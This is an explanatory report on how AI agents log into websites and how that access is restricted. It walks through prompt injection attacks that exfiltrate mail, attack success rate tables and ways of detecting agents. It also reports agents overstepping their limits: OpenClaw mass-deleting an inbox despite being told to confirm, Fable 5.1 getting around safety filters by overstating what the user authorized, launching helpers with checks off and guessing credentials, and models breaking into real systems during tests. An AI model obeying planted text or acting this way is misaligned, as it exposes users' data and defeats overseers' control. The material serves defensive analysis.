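# Restricting AI agents from logging into websites or joining social networks: options, tradeoffs and precedents

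## What happens when an AI agent logs in or opens an account?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using a browser or other software. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about flights, an agent can open the airline's website and change a booking. To do that, it usually needs access to somebody's account. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economics paper on who should control such access, points out that for most of the internet's history the holder of an account was also the person operating it. Passwords, terms of service and fraud checks were designed on that assumption.

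Several companies now offer such agents to the public. OpenAI launched its "dots", assistants that keep working between chats, in September 2026 and extended them to its Plus subscription on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a dot will catch a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, watch apartment listings across websites, or notice that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and start a refund request once the user approves. Meta's Muse, launched in the United States in September, sends email, books travel, fills out forms and negotiates on a person's behalf (Meta, 2026). Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge that names Google and Instinct as companies making similar promises about their agents. These sales descriptions don't show whether people want the agents. Ortutay's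 Associated Press report on the Muse launch, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), ends by asking whether people will actually use it.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a Thursday morning flight to the afternoon if the change costs no more than $80. The agent opens the airline's site in a browser. With dots and Muse, that browser runs in the AI company's cloud, not on the traveller's laptop.

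The agent then has to convert the page into a form that a language model can process. One method is to take screenshots. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since retired, describes an agent that took screenshots of its browser window and used them to work out where to click. The other method is to use the page's code, from which browsers can produce an "accessibility tree". This is a structured list of what is on the page (a button labelled "Change flight", an empty field labelled "Booking reference"), and it exists mainly so that screen readers can describe pages to blind users. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a Microsoft tool that gives the model this tree instead of raw screenshots. Some agents can use both methods. Nous Research's documentation for its open-source Hermes agent includes commands to save a screenshot, click at given coordinates and type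 into a field, as well as a way to fetch the accessibility tree.

The model receives the goal and the current state of the page, and returns an action such as "click", "type" or "scroll". Ordinary code carries out the action in the browser, and the cycle repeats with the updated page. BetterLink's *What Is a Browser Agent?* (2026) treats this cycle as the core of every browser agent. A fare list, a seat map and a pop-up selling insurance each add more cycles.

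At each turn, the airline receives a request from a browser. The request contains the address of the page, the network address of the computer that sent it, a line of text identifying the browser, and any cookies, small pieces of text that the site stored in that browser earlier. Scripts on the page can also report mouse movements and timing. An ordinary request has no field for whether a person or a model chose the click.

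The airline asks for a password at "My trips". Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security-news site's summary of OpenAI's help pages, describes how a dot signs in. The dot requests a login, and the user picks a saved one in a password manager, checks the web address and approves. OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. The airline's server checks the password and returns a session cookie, a long random string that the browser attaches to every later request in place of the password. The dot stays signed in until the session expires, so the traveller doesn't have to approve a login at every visit.

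The last click commits the traveller to a new flight, and perhaps to a charge. OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, describes a further check for US subscribers to the Pro plan. The user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the agent pays with a substitute card credential. In the same notes, OpenAI warns that some websites may not support purchases by agents.

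Many things can interrupt the sequence earlier. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer who tried OpenAI's remote browser in August 2026 found that security measures on some sites prevented login. Another site showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate people from programs, which the reviewer had to solve by hand. A site with a plain username and password worked. This was one person's test of a new feature, but it fits a wider pattern in which the agent's competence is no longer the main obstacle. *Building Browser Agents* reports that WebVoyager, a 2024 system, completed about 59% of the tasks in a test on real websites, and that a later system, Browser Use, reached 89.1% on 586 tasks from the same test. The paper cautions that such scores are weak evidence of reliability in long-running work. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*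 (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that since late 2025, what an agent can do has depended largely on whether other companies let it in.

### Three ways into an account

The agent can work inside a browser where the user has already signed in. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes such an agent in the company's own browser, Atlas, and Pattison and colleagues mention browser plug-ins and the agent software OpenClaw, which can take control of a browser that is already logged in. The user doesn't give the agent a password. The agent's requests carry the user's session cookie and come from the user's device and network address, so to the airline they look like they come from one busy customer. The airline can end the session, but that signs the customer out too. Atlas also offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent uses no existing cookies and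 logs in to accounts only with specific approval.

The second route is credential sharing, in which the user gives a third party the password or a logged-in session. An agent on a remote computer generally needs this unless the site offers a better option. If the agent logs in with the password, the airline sees a login from an unfamiliar machine. According to the British website Buzz Manchester, sites treat ChatGPT's login as a sign-in from a new device, and some let the user mark it as trusted. The airline can end the remote session and leave the customer's phone signed in, but an agent that can still use the password can sign in again until the customer changes it or disconnects the password manager. If the agent uses a copied session cookie instead, the airline has more trouble telling it from theft, because one session is in use at two network addresses in both cases.

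Both OpenAI and Meta stress that the model never sees the password, which keeps the model from leaking it but does not limit what the agent can do once logged in. Notebookcheck drew this distinction when OpenAI added a sign-in form to its remote browser in August 2026. The user types the password into the form, but the open session stays on a computer at OpenAI. Through that session, the agent can do most of what the customer can do. The narrower limits come from the agent's maker. OpenAI, for instance, requires the user to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money. A bank cannot tell from its side of the session whether any such rule applies.

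A site can avoid much of this by issuing a scoped token, a revocable key that lets software do named things in an account without knowing the password. In the flight example, the agent's maker sends the traveller to a page run by the airline. The traveller signs in there, reads a list of the requested permissions ("view bookings", "change bookings") and approves some or all of them. The airline then issues a key that works only for the approved operations. The agent uses the key through an API, an interface for programs that bypasses the web pages. The airline knows which company's software is calling, for which customer and for what purpose. Either the airline or the customer can cancel that key without affecting the password or any other session. Email services commonly divide permissions this way, and Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. OpenAI's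 *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a July 2025 product that combined connections to Gmail and GitHub, direct API access, and a visual browser in which the user could log in to any website.

An agent can use a token only if the site offers one. Zhang and Xu observe that API access usually depends on which endpoints and developer agreements the platform chooses to provide. If the airline has no such interface for rebooking, or prefers to keep customers on its own pages, the traveller who wants an agent to rebook must give it a password or let it use a logged-in browser.

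### Four levels of access

How an agent gains access does not determine what it may do afterwards. Restrictions make more sense when they distinguish four levels of access, because the possible harm differs at each.

1. Reading public pages, such as fares and timetables. The agent needs no account, and the site's worries are mostly about load and copying.
2. Reading inside an account. This exposes bookings, balances and private messages, including messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them.
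3. Taking state-changing actions, meaning anything that alters something on the service: a payment, a post, a message, a cancellation. Mistakes here outlast the session. So does the damage from prompt injection, text planted in a page or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction.
4. Holding an agent-run account, which the agent operates as itself or under a persona, and not as a named user's stand-in.

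The order is not strict. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (July 2026 version) describes a browser that was confined to public pages and stopped whenever a site required a login or a payment. It could still message businesses for quotes through public forms, which is a state-changing action. The boundary between the second and third levels is also weak, because a session cookie normally gives access to both. A site that wants to let agents read an account without acting in it needs scoped tokens, or a fresh check before each important action, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

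### Delegated agents, agent-run accounts and crawlers

The agent that rebooks the flight is a delegated agent, which means it acts for a particular user, inside that user's account and within the permission given. Zhang and Xu set four conditions for this relationship. The user must be able to revoke the agent's authority. The agent must act as the user's representative, not as a new account owner. It may not exceed the user's own permissions. Finally, the delegation may affect only whether the user exercises an existing right by hand or through a program, and may not create a new right.

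An agent can also open its own account by applying the same loop to a sign-up form. The model supplies a name, an email address and perhaps a phone number, then ticks the box that accepts the terms. But the agent is not acting with an existing customer's permission, which breaks Zhang and Xu's second condition. Their case for delegation does not help such an agent, since they say it does not entitle agent providers to enter a platform without a user's authorization. The site can close the account, but finding the person responsible is harder, and that person can have the agent sign up again.

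A bot is any automated program that uses an online service. AI agents differ from crawlers, an older kind of bot that reads pages in bulk, for example for a search engine or to collect training data for a language model. Websites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages they ask crawlers not to fetch, but compliance is voluntary.

Rules written for one of these three often catch the others. A clause in a site's terms that forbids "bots" or "automated access" covers a price-scraping crawler, a spammer's thousand fake profiles and a customer's own assistant. Detection software can also confuse them. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists being mistaken for a scraper among the reasons that agents get blocked. Pattison and colleagues argue that the difference should matter a lot, because most earlier bots did things no human user could do,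 while a delegated agent can stay within what its user is able and allowed to do by hand. They advocate agent access, and one of them works at Imbue, an AI company. They also concede that the categories overlap. An agent asked to choose a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages, so it is both a delegated agent and a crawler to the sites that publish them.

Conversely, a law that let customers use an agent to access their bank accounts would not settle whether a social network must host personas that don't act on any customer's behalf.

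### Who can restrict access

Five parties can keep an agent out or limit what it does.

| Party | Lever |
|---|---|
| The agent's maker | Leaves out sign-in, blocks listed sites, makes the user approve or perform certain actions |
| The user, or the user's employer | Withholds the login, sets permissions, clears cookies, disconnects apps |
| The website | Forbids agents in its terms, blocks requests, ends sessions, closes accounts, grants or refuses tokens |
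| The network intermediary | Filters traffic for many websites before it reaches them |
| The state | Courts uphold or reject a site's ban; legislatures forbid, permit or require access |

Network intermediaries such as Cloudflare stand between websites and their visitors, so a change in their default settings can affect agents on many sites whose owners never considered whether to allow them. Cloudflare also offers a free check, Turnstile, that any site can use to test whether a visitor is human. The most important government tool in American disputes so far is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorized access to computers.

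Employers can limit how their employees use agents. OpenAI's agent mode, since retired, was off by default in enterprise workspaces, and workspace owners could have particular domains blocked for everyone in the workspace.

An agent's maker can quickly change whether it lets the agent log in to websites, and OpenAI has both tightened and loosened its limits. In July 2025 its agent let users log in to any website by taking over the browser. A year later its new cloud browser accepted no credentials. That browser gained a sign-in form on August 25, 2026, and dots gained the use of saved passwords on December 2. No court, legislature or website had to agree to any of these changes. But a maker's limits apply only to its own product, and someone who runs an open-source agent on a home computer can remove such limits from the code.

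## What can go wrong inside an account, and how do agents' makers limit it?

An agent that misreads a public timetable gives its user a wrong answer, but if it makes the same mistake while signed in to the airline, it can cancel the user's ticket. A login also gives the agent access to private material and often a way into other accounts, since anyone who can read a person's email can usually reset that person's password at a shop. OpenAI warns in its guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what anyone has authorized it to do there.

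Since 1995, web browsers have contained part of this danger with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A person can keep a bank and an unfamiliar blog open in neighbouring tabs because code on the blog can't read the bank's page. The policy restricts the websites' code, but an agent working in both tabs can read both. *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (Darinor, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an attacker could get around the policy by planting text on one page that got the agent to read data from another site.

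### How planted text takes over an agent

Suppose the traveller from the flight example connects an email account to the agent and asks it to compare three hotels. Someone has posted a guest review on one hotel's page that contains instructions for any software reading it to find a certain kind of message in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address.

The agent loads the page, and its software gives the model the text and the traveller's request as one stream. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about this problem for years, regards that as the central difficulty. In August 2025 he wrote that despite many attempts, nobody had shown a convincing way to make a model separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. If the model takes the review for part of its task, it opens the mailbox, which the traveller has allowed it to do, and sends out what it finds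 by email, through a form, or just by loading a web address that contains the data. It then returns a comparison of three hotels, which may show no sign that it sent the data. A log of the agent's steps would show this, but such logs are long and few users read them.

In this case, the mail provider has received ordinary requests from a customer's valid session. Nobody has stolen a password, and the provider's software has no bug.

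The security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2025 against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Willison recounts that a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit thread, and a malicious post in the thread led the agent to look up the user's email address, start an account recovery and read the resulting code from Gmail. Perplexity issued fixes, but Brave later reported that they had failed. Brave was developing its own agent and had a commercial interest in a rival's flaws. Willison, who has no such product, found the demonstration convincing but thought Brave's proposed remedy was too simple.

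Hostile text can also arrive in the mailbox itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for a month of internal messages. The agent encounters that request when a user asks it to summarize the inbox. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim.

### Untrusted input, private data and the power to act

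Willison proposed a rule of thumb for such cases in June 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) summarizes this "lethal trifecta": a system is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the idea. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

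- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. The rule is broader than Willison's because it includes the words "change state", which cover a hijacked agent that deletes files or buys something without sending any data to the attacker.

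Meta gives the example of an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that reads and answers mail. A spam message contains an instruction to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can prevent the theft in three ways. If Email-Bot processes only mail from trusted senders, the message never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment without real mail, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can write only to known recipients, or only after a person has read the draft, the attacker may still mislead the agent but doesn't receive the data.

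Trail of Bits, a security company, attacked real products and found that the potential harm grew in a similar way. According to its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), injected text alone can plant false information in a user's chat history. With a route to an outside server, the attacker can also extract that history. If the agent has tools that fetch the user's private data, the attacker can steal that data too. The company also warns that many AI browsers run on versions of Chromium (the open-source base of Google's browser) that are weeks or months behind on security patches.

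An agent in a logged-in browser starts with everything on Meta's list. The open web supplies the untrusted input, and the session cookie usually gives the agent both access to private data and the power to act. Confining the agent to one website offers limited protection, because email accounts and social networks hold strangers' messages alongside private data. A bank's pages contain less text from outsiders, but they still include payment references written by other people.

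Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. It doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or prevent the milder results of injection, such as a false statement in the agent's answer. It also treats some matters of degree as yes-or-no, such as whether a source is trustworthy. An attacker may have taken over a trusted friend's email account, for example. But the rule is useful for sorting restrictions by which property each one removes.

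### How often do attacks succeed?

The best figures on attack success rates come from the companies that make the agents, and the rates have fallen quickly. When Anthropic piloted a Chrome extension in August 2025, 23.6% of its test attacks succeeded against the agent in autonomous mode. After the company added safeguards, 11.2% succeeded, a rate Willison called catastrophic. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was tested operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. An attacker given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

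Attacks on Opus 4.6 must have succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and almost never in others. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts, but the measured rate was still below 80% after 200.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card has much lower figures for browsers. Its browser test uses 110 environments, each containing a strong attack that the model is certain to encounter, with ten attempts per environment. A program checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic ran the test first on the model alone and then in "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode uses probes to inspect incoming content for planted instructions and a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

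| Test | Model | Attempts | Success without injection defences | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Graphical interface, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 | 78.6% by the last attempt | 57.1% by the last attempt |
| Browser, September 2026 | Fable 5 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 6.04% of attempts (18 scenarios) | 0.09% (1 scenario) |
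| Browser, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts (10 scenarios) | 0% |
| Browser, September 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 0.28% of attempts (2 scenarios) | 0% |
| Graphical interface, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts (2 scenarios) | 0.07% (2 scenarios) |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts (38 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 scenarios) |

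The tests differ too much for the table to show a single downward trend. The February row measures whether an attacker ever succeeded, while the September percentages measure the share of individual attempts that succeeded, which gives a smaller number. The browser results are still a real improvement on 2025. The Decoder reports a similar improvement for Claude Opus 5, with no successful attacks in an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios.

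Zero successes in 110 scenarios would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet. They are not a random sample. Red-teamers, people hired to attack a system in order to test it, developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against the newer models. A real attacker would adapt. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In the coding rows, for example, an earlier version of the automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against the undefended Fable 5.1, while a version trained for longer on more varied attacks succeeded in 56.87%. Anthropic regards the later version as unrealistically strong because it had trained on the same scenarios used in the test.

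Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model when a separate safety filter flags a possible cybersecurity or biology problem. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 attacks that succeeded without safeguards came in attempts that an older model had taken over. A user who picks an agent for its newest model may therefore sometimes be exposed to the older model's weaknesses.

Outside Anthropic, the security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which it created with the British and American government AI testing institutes and with model developers. In results Anthropic published, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the other models fell between 24% and 53%, so the choice of agent matters a good deal. Scores also depend on the test. The Decoder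 reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries on an earlier edition of the benchmark, while Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model on a larger one.

Low failure rates can still matter when an attacker can easily reach many agents. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1% of single attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark. If failures were spread evenly, a hostile email that reached a million inboxes read by such agents would hijack about a thousand of them. But one email would probably work on far more than that or on almost none, because identical agents tend to fail on the same text.

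Researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in shipped products. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an incentive to emphasize the risk, while the laboratories have an incentive to play it down. The evidence suggests that successful injection against the best-defended browser agents is uncommon but not solved, so a design that is safe only if the model never follows planted text is still risky.

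### Errors with no attacker

An agent can do damage without anyone deceiving it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, when it began deleting the messages in Yue's inbox en masse. According to Krebs on Security, Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, and had to run to the computer after failing to stop it with messages from a phone. In a shopping account, the same kind of mistake would be an order the user didn't want, which the shop may take back, but there is no reliable way to take back a sent message.

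Unrequested messages have caused trouble inside companies too. HackerNoobTips (2026), a security tutorial site, describes an incident that Meta confirmed in March 2026. An internal agent posted a wrong answer on a company forum without approval, and the events that followed exposed company and user data to unauthorized employees for about two hours. The tutorial is a secondhand account, but if it has the sequence right, the agent could cause the exposure without having access to the exposed data, because people believed what it posted.

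Much of this overreach looks like overeagerness. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking an agent to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, then leaving the room and returning to see it opening windows in Firefox and later in Safari, although the request had not mentioned browsers. Nothing bad happened, but the agent was using Willison's regular Firefox, and most people stay signed in to websites in their regular browser.

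Anthropic found similar behaviour with higher stakes when it monitored its own staff's use of its models. In rare cases Fable 5.1 or its sibling Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. The company puts all of these below 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Some of the simulated computer tasks used in training had also accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related behaviour then appeared in tasks outside that training set. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training runs.

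Training can reduce overreach. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This comparison covers only two models from one company on one kind of task.

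### What each of the makers' limits removes

**Browsing while logged out** is the most thorough of the limits, because it removes both the private data in accounts and most of the agent's power to act. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode. Meta recommends a similar setup for web research agents, with a sealed-off browser, no saved sessions and little private information beyond the user's request. An attacker who hijacks such an agent has no mailbox to search. Some risk remains, because the user may have typed private data into the conversation, such as a home address or a medical question, and the agent can still submit public forms. The agent also can't do any task that happens inside an account, including the flight change.

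One limit is to have the user type the password, or a password manager fill it in, where the model can't see it. A hijacked agent then can't disclose the password, and the user gets a chance to notice a fake login page. But the open session still gives the agent private data and the power to act, so this limit removes none of the three properties on Meta's list. If the session belongs to an email account, the agent may also be able to reset passwords elsewhere, as Brave's demonstration with the recovery code suggests. The user also has to be available to log in again when a session expires. Password managers make this less work, but they also make it easier to approve a login without much thought.

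Atlas went further at its launch in October 2025. Its agent mode could not access saved passwords or autofill data, download files, install extensions or run code in the browser. OpenAI's dots can use saved passwords, which is more convenient but gives up some of that separation.

**Blocked sites and categories.** A maker can stop its agent from opening bank websites, or any site that asks for a login. OpenAI's cloud browser had the login rule in July 2026 and dropped it in August. A block enforced by software doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so it holds even if planted text misleads the model. But it protects only what is on the list. A maker that blocks banks but allows email leaves open the account where many other services send recovery codes. Blocking email too would protect more people, but it would end one of the main uses that OpenAI and Meta advertise. Category blocks also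 stop customers who have a good reason to use a site and would accept the risk, and those customers usually have no say.

**Lists of permitted sites.** An agent can instead be blocked from every site except those on a list. Claude for Chrome has a version of this in its site-level permissions, which the user can grant or revoke at any time. For a travel assistant that knows its user's details, Meta suggests letting the agent load only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself. That prevents stolen data from leaving inside a web address, as in the hotel example. A short list also keeps the agent away from most hostile pages. It doesn't help against hostile text on a permitted site, such as a review or an email, and if the list includes a service that can send messages, the agent still has a way to get data out. The list also limits what the agent can do for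 the user, since it can't find the cheapest hotel on the web if it may visit only three sites. A user who must approve each new site will probably start approving all of them.

**Approval before payment or posting.** Anthropic announced in 2025 that its Chrome extension would by default ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. OpenAI says that dots ask before they pay or book. Requiring approval takes away the agent's freedom to act alone, but unlike most of these limits, it works against both attackers and plain errors. A person who reads "cancel booking" on the confirmation screen can stop the mistake whatever caused it. The protection covers only actions that trigger a request for approval. Reading the mailbox and loading a web page normally don't, and the theft described above involves both.

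How the maker builds the approval step matters as much as whether it exists. Yue's request for confirmation was an instruction to the model, and the model did not follow it. When the surrounding software requires confirmation, the payment can't go through until the user responds. OpenAI's fingerprint or face check for purchases by its US Pro subscribers works this way.

Even a well-built approval step depends on the person using it. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about these risks. Approval also takes time. An assistant that monitors prices overnight is much less useful if it must wake its owner, and Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses, such as background work, fit badly with human approval. In Anthropic's auto mode, which is one response, a classifier does part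 of the checking. The zero in the browser test comes from that arrangement. The user has less to check, but the final check is then done by software that can also be wrong.

An employer's administrators can switch an agent off, or block it from particular sites, for everyone at once, as OpenAI's enterprise customers could with its agent mode. This suits organizations because an employee who takes a risk to save time is often not the one who would bear the loss. In its enterprise guide, OpenAI tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. These settings apply only to what the employer manages. An employee who finds the company's agent too restricted can run another one on a home laptop and give it the work password. Strict settings may therefore lead some employees to use agents where administrators can't see it, and no one seems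 to have measured how often that happens.

### Limiting the network as well as the model

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these cases.

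The testers had set the models to work on attack exercises, so these incidents give no estimate of how often a delegated agent will break into something during an ordinary task such as booking a hotel. They do suggest that a limit belongs on the network connection. Everyone involved believed that the models could not reach real systems, and relied on that belief instead of checking the connection. If the test machines had been unable to reach the internet, the models' mistake about where they were would have harmed nobody outside the test.

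The September system card adds that outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the incidents. It also reports a milder case in which an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company that can't rely on its own tests to reveal such behaviour has good reason to restrict which addresses an agent's computer can contact, using software the model doesn't control. Makers can do this for consumer agents that run in their own cloud, but, like a list of permitted sites, the restriction makes the agent less useful for open-ended work on the web.

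### OpenClaw and agents on the user's own machine

All of this assumes that an agent's maker runs it or at least controls its settings. OpenClaw's maker does neither. Users install the agent, which first appeared in November 2025, on their own computers and connect it to whatever they like. Krebs on Security notes that it is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, including mail, calendar, files and chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. To isolate it, James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show *Risky Business*, recommends a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one), a separate network and strict firewall rules, but he thinks far too many people skip all of these.

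OpenClaw had a poor security record in its first months, and many of the problems came from how people set it up. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company DVULN, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the open internet after a cursory search. A stranger could use a misconfigured page, without any prompt injection, to read every credential the agent used and months of private messages from connected services. The stranger could also write to the owner's contacts under the owner's name, or alter what the owner saw. O'Reilly also showed how easily an attacker could spread harmful add-ons through ClawHub, the public collection of "skills" that connect OpenClaw to other programs.

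Some people became OpenClaw users without knowing it. In January 2026, an attacker planted an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an agent to sort bug reports, and it read the title. The attacker also exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers whose owners had chosen none of its settings.

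O'Reilly nevertheless expects such agents to spread, because they are useful and cheap. Commercial makers can tighten their products after each incident, and the test results suggest that this helps considerably. An OpenClaw user benefits from those changes only if they choose a well-defended underlying model. The user also chooses the approval steps, blocked sites and network limits, and the operators of the websites the agent visits have no control over those choices.

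## Can a website tell an agent from a person, and one agent from another?

An airline might let agents look up bookings but not change them, or admit one company's agent and refuse another's. Either rule works only if the airline can recognize an agent. Unless the agent identifies itself, the airline has to rely on indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence comes with the first request, and the rest builds up only after the visitor has clicked and typed for a while. Most of this evidence is weaker when the agent runs in the customer's own browser, because the agent then looks much like the customer.

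### Names and network addresses

The simplest signal is the User-Agent, the line of text that identifies the browser in each request. Crawlers often put their own name there, as OpenAI's GPTBot does. A site can refuse requests under that name, or use robots.txt to ask the crawler to stay away. But a program can send any name, so a filter on names mostly stops programs that give their real one. Sites catch some false names by comparing this line with the details the browser gives to scripts on the page. An agent running in the customer's own copy of Chrome passes that comparison, because the browser is Chrome.

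The visitor's network address is harder to fake. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites, sent six AI agents and several older automation tools to them, and also visited the sites by hand. They recorded 1,383 visits in January and February 2026. ChatGPT agent always connected through Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union, which made it easy to spot. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, each connected through more than 30 networks, and a reputation service classed only 1% or 2% of their addresses as data centres. Agents running on the researchers' laptops had the same address as the researchers. A site that blocks data-centre addresses would therefore stop ChatGPT agent and some people on company networks, but miss any agent on a customer's home connection.

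### Browser and connection fingerprints

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. The list's contents and order vary between programs, so they form a "TLS fingerprint", named after the encryption protocol. Scripts on the page can then build a browser fingerprint from details such as screen size, installed fonts and the number of processor cores.

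These details can reveal an agent that runs on its maker's computers. ChatGPT agent reported an unusual screen size, 1280 by 960 pixels, and 13 processor cores, both in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues and in *FP-Agent*, a separate study from the University of California, Davis (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). The Davis researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and compared those runs with 546 sessions by 56 undergraduates, who used their own computers.

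An agent running on the user's machine mostly shares that machine's browser fingerprint. In the Davis study, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. None of the students shared a fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues point out that this was because the students and the agents used different computers. A student who installed Claude for Chrome could well have the same fingerprint whether or not the agent was working.

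Both teams trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify whether each visit came from a person or a particular tool. The F1 score in the right-hand column combines the share of a group's visits that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues, accuracy | Wang and colleagues, F1 score |
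|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | not tested |
| TLS fingerprint | 45.4% | not tested |
| Address and TLS fingerprint | 80.6% | not tested |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% | 0.82 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour | not tested | 0.9994 |
| Everything the study collected | 99.3% | 1.0 |

The 99.3% in the first study is less useful to a real website than it looks, because all the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux laptops and did not include the variety of browsers that the public uses. Some agents offer "stealth" modes to make themselves less conspicuous, but in that study these modes often made them more conspicuous, because they produced combinations of details that real browsers rarely have.

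### Mouse, keyboard and timing

Behaviour was the strongest evidence in the Davis study. A person's mouse produces a continuous trail of positions between clicks, but the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. Some agents pasted whole passages into a field, and others typed with a few thousandths of a second between keystrokes. The students were slower and much less regular.

Commercial detectors have used such signals for years, but most of them sort visitors into only two classes, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on an AI agent's sessions. Three of the four each misclassified between 30% and 39% of those sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third class and trained on examples of it, three types of detector missed none. The signals that identified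 the agent came from Playwright, the software that operated the browser, and not from the language model's reasoning. The study tested only one agent, Claude. Its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent filled in forms and read pages, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

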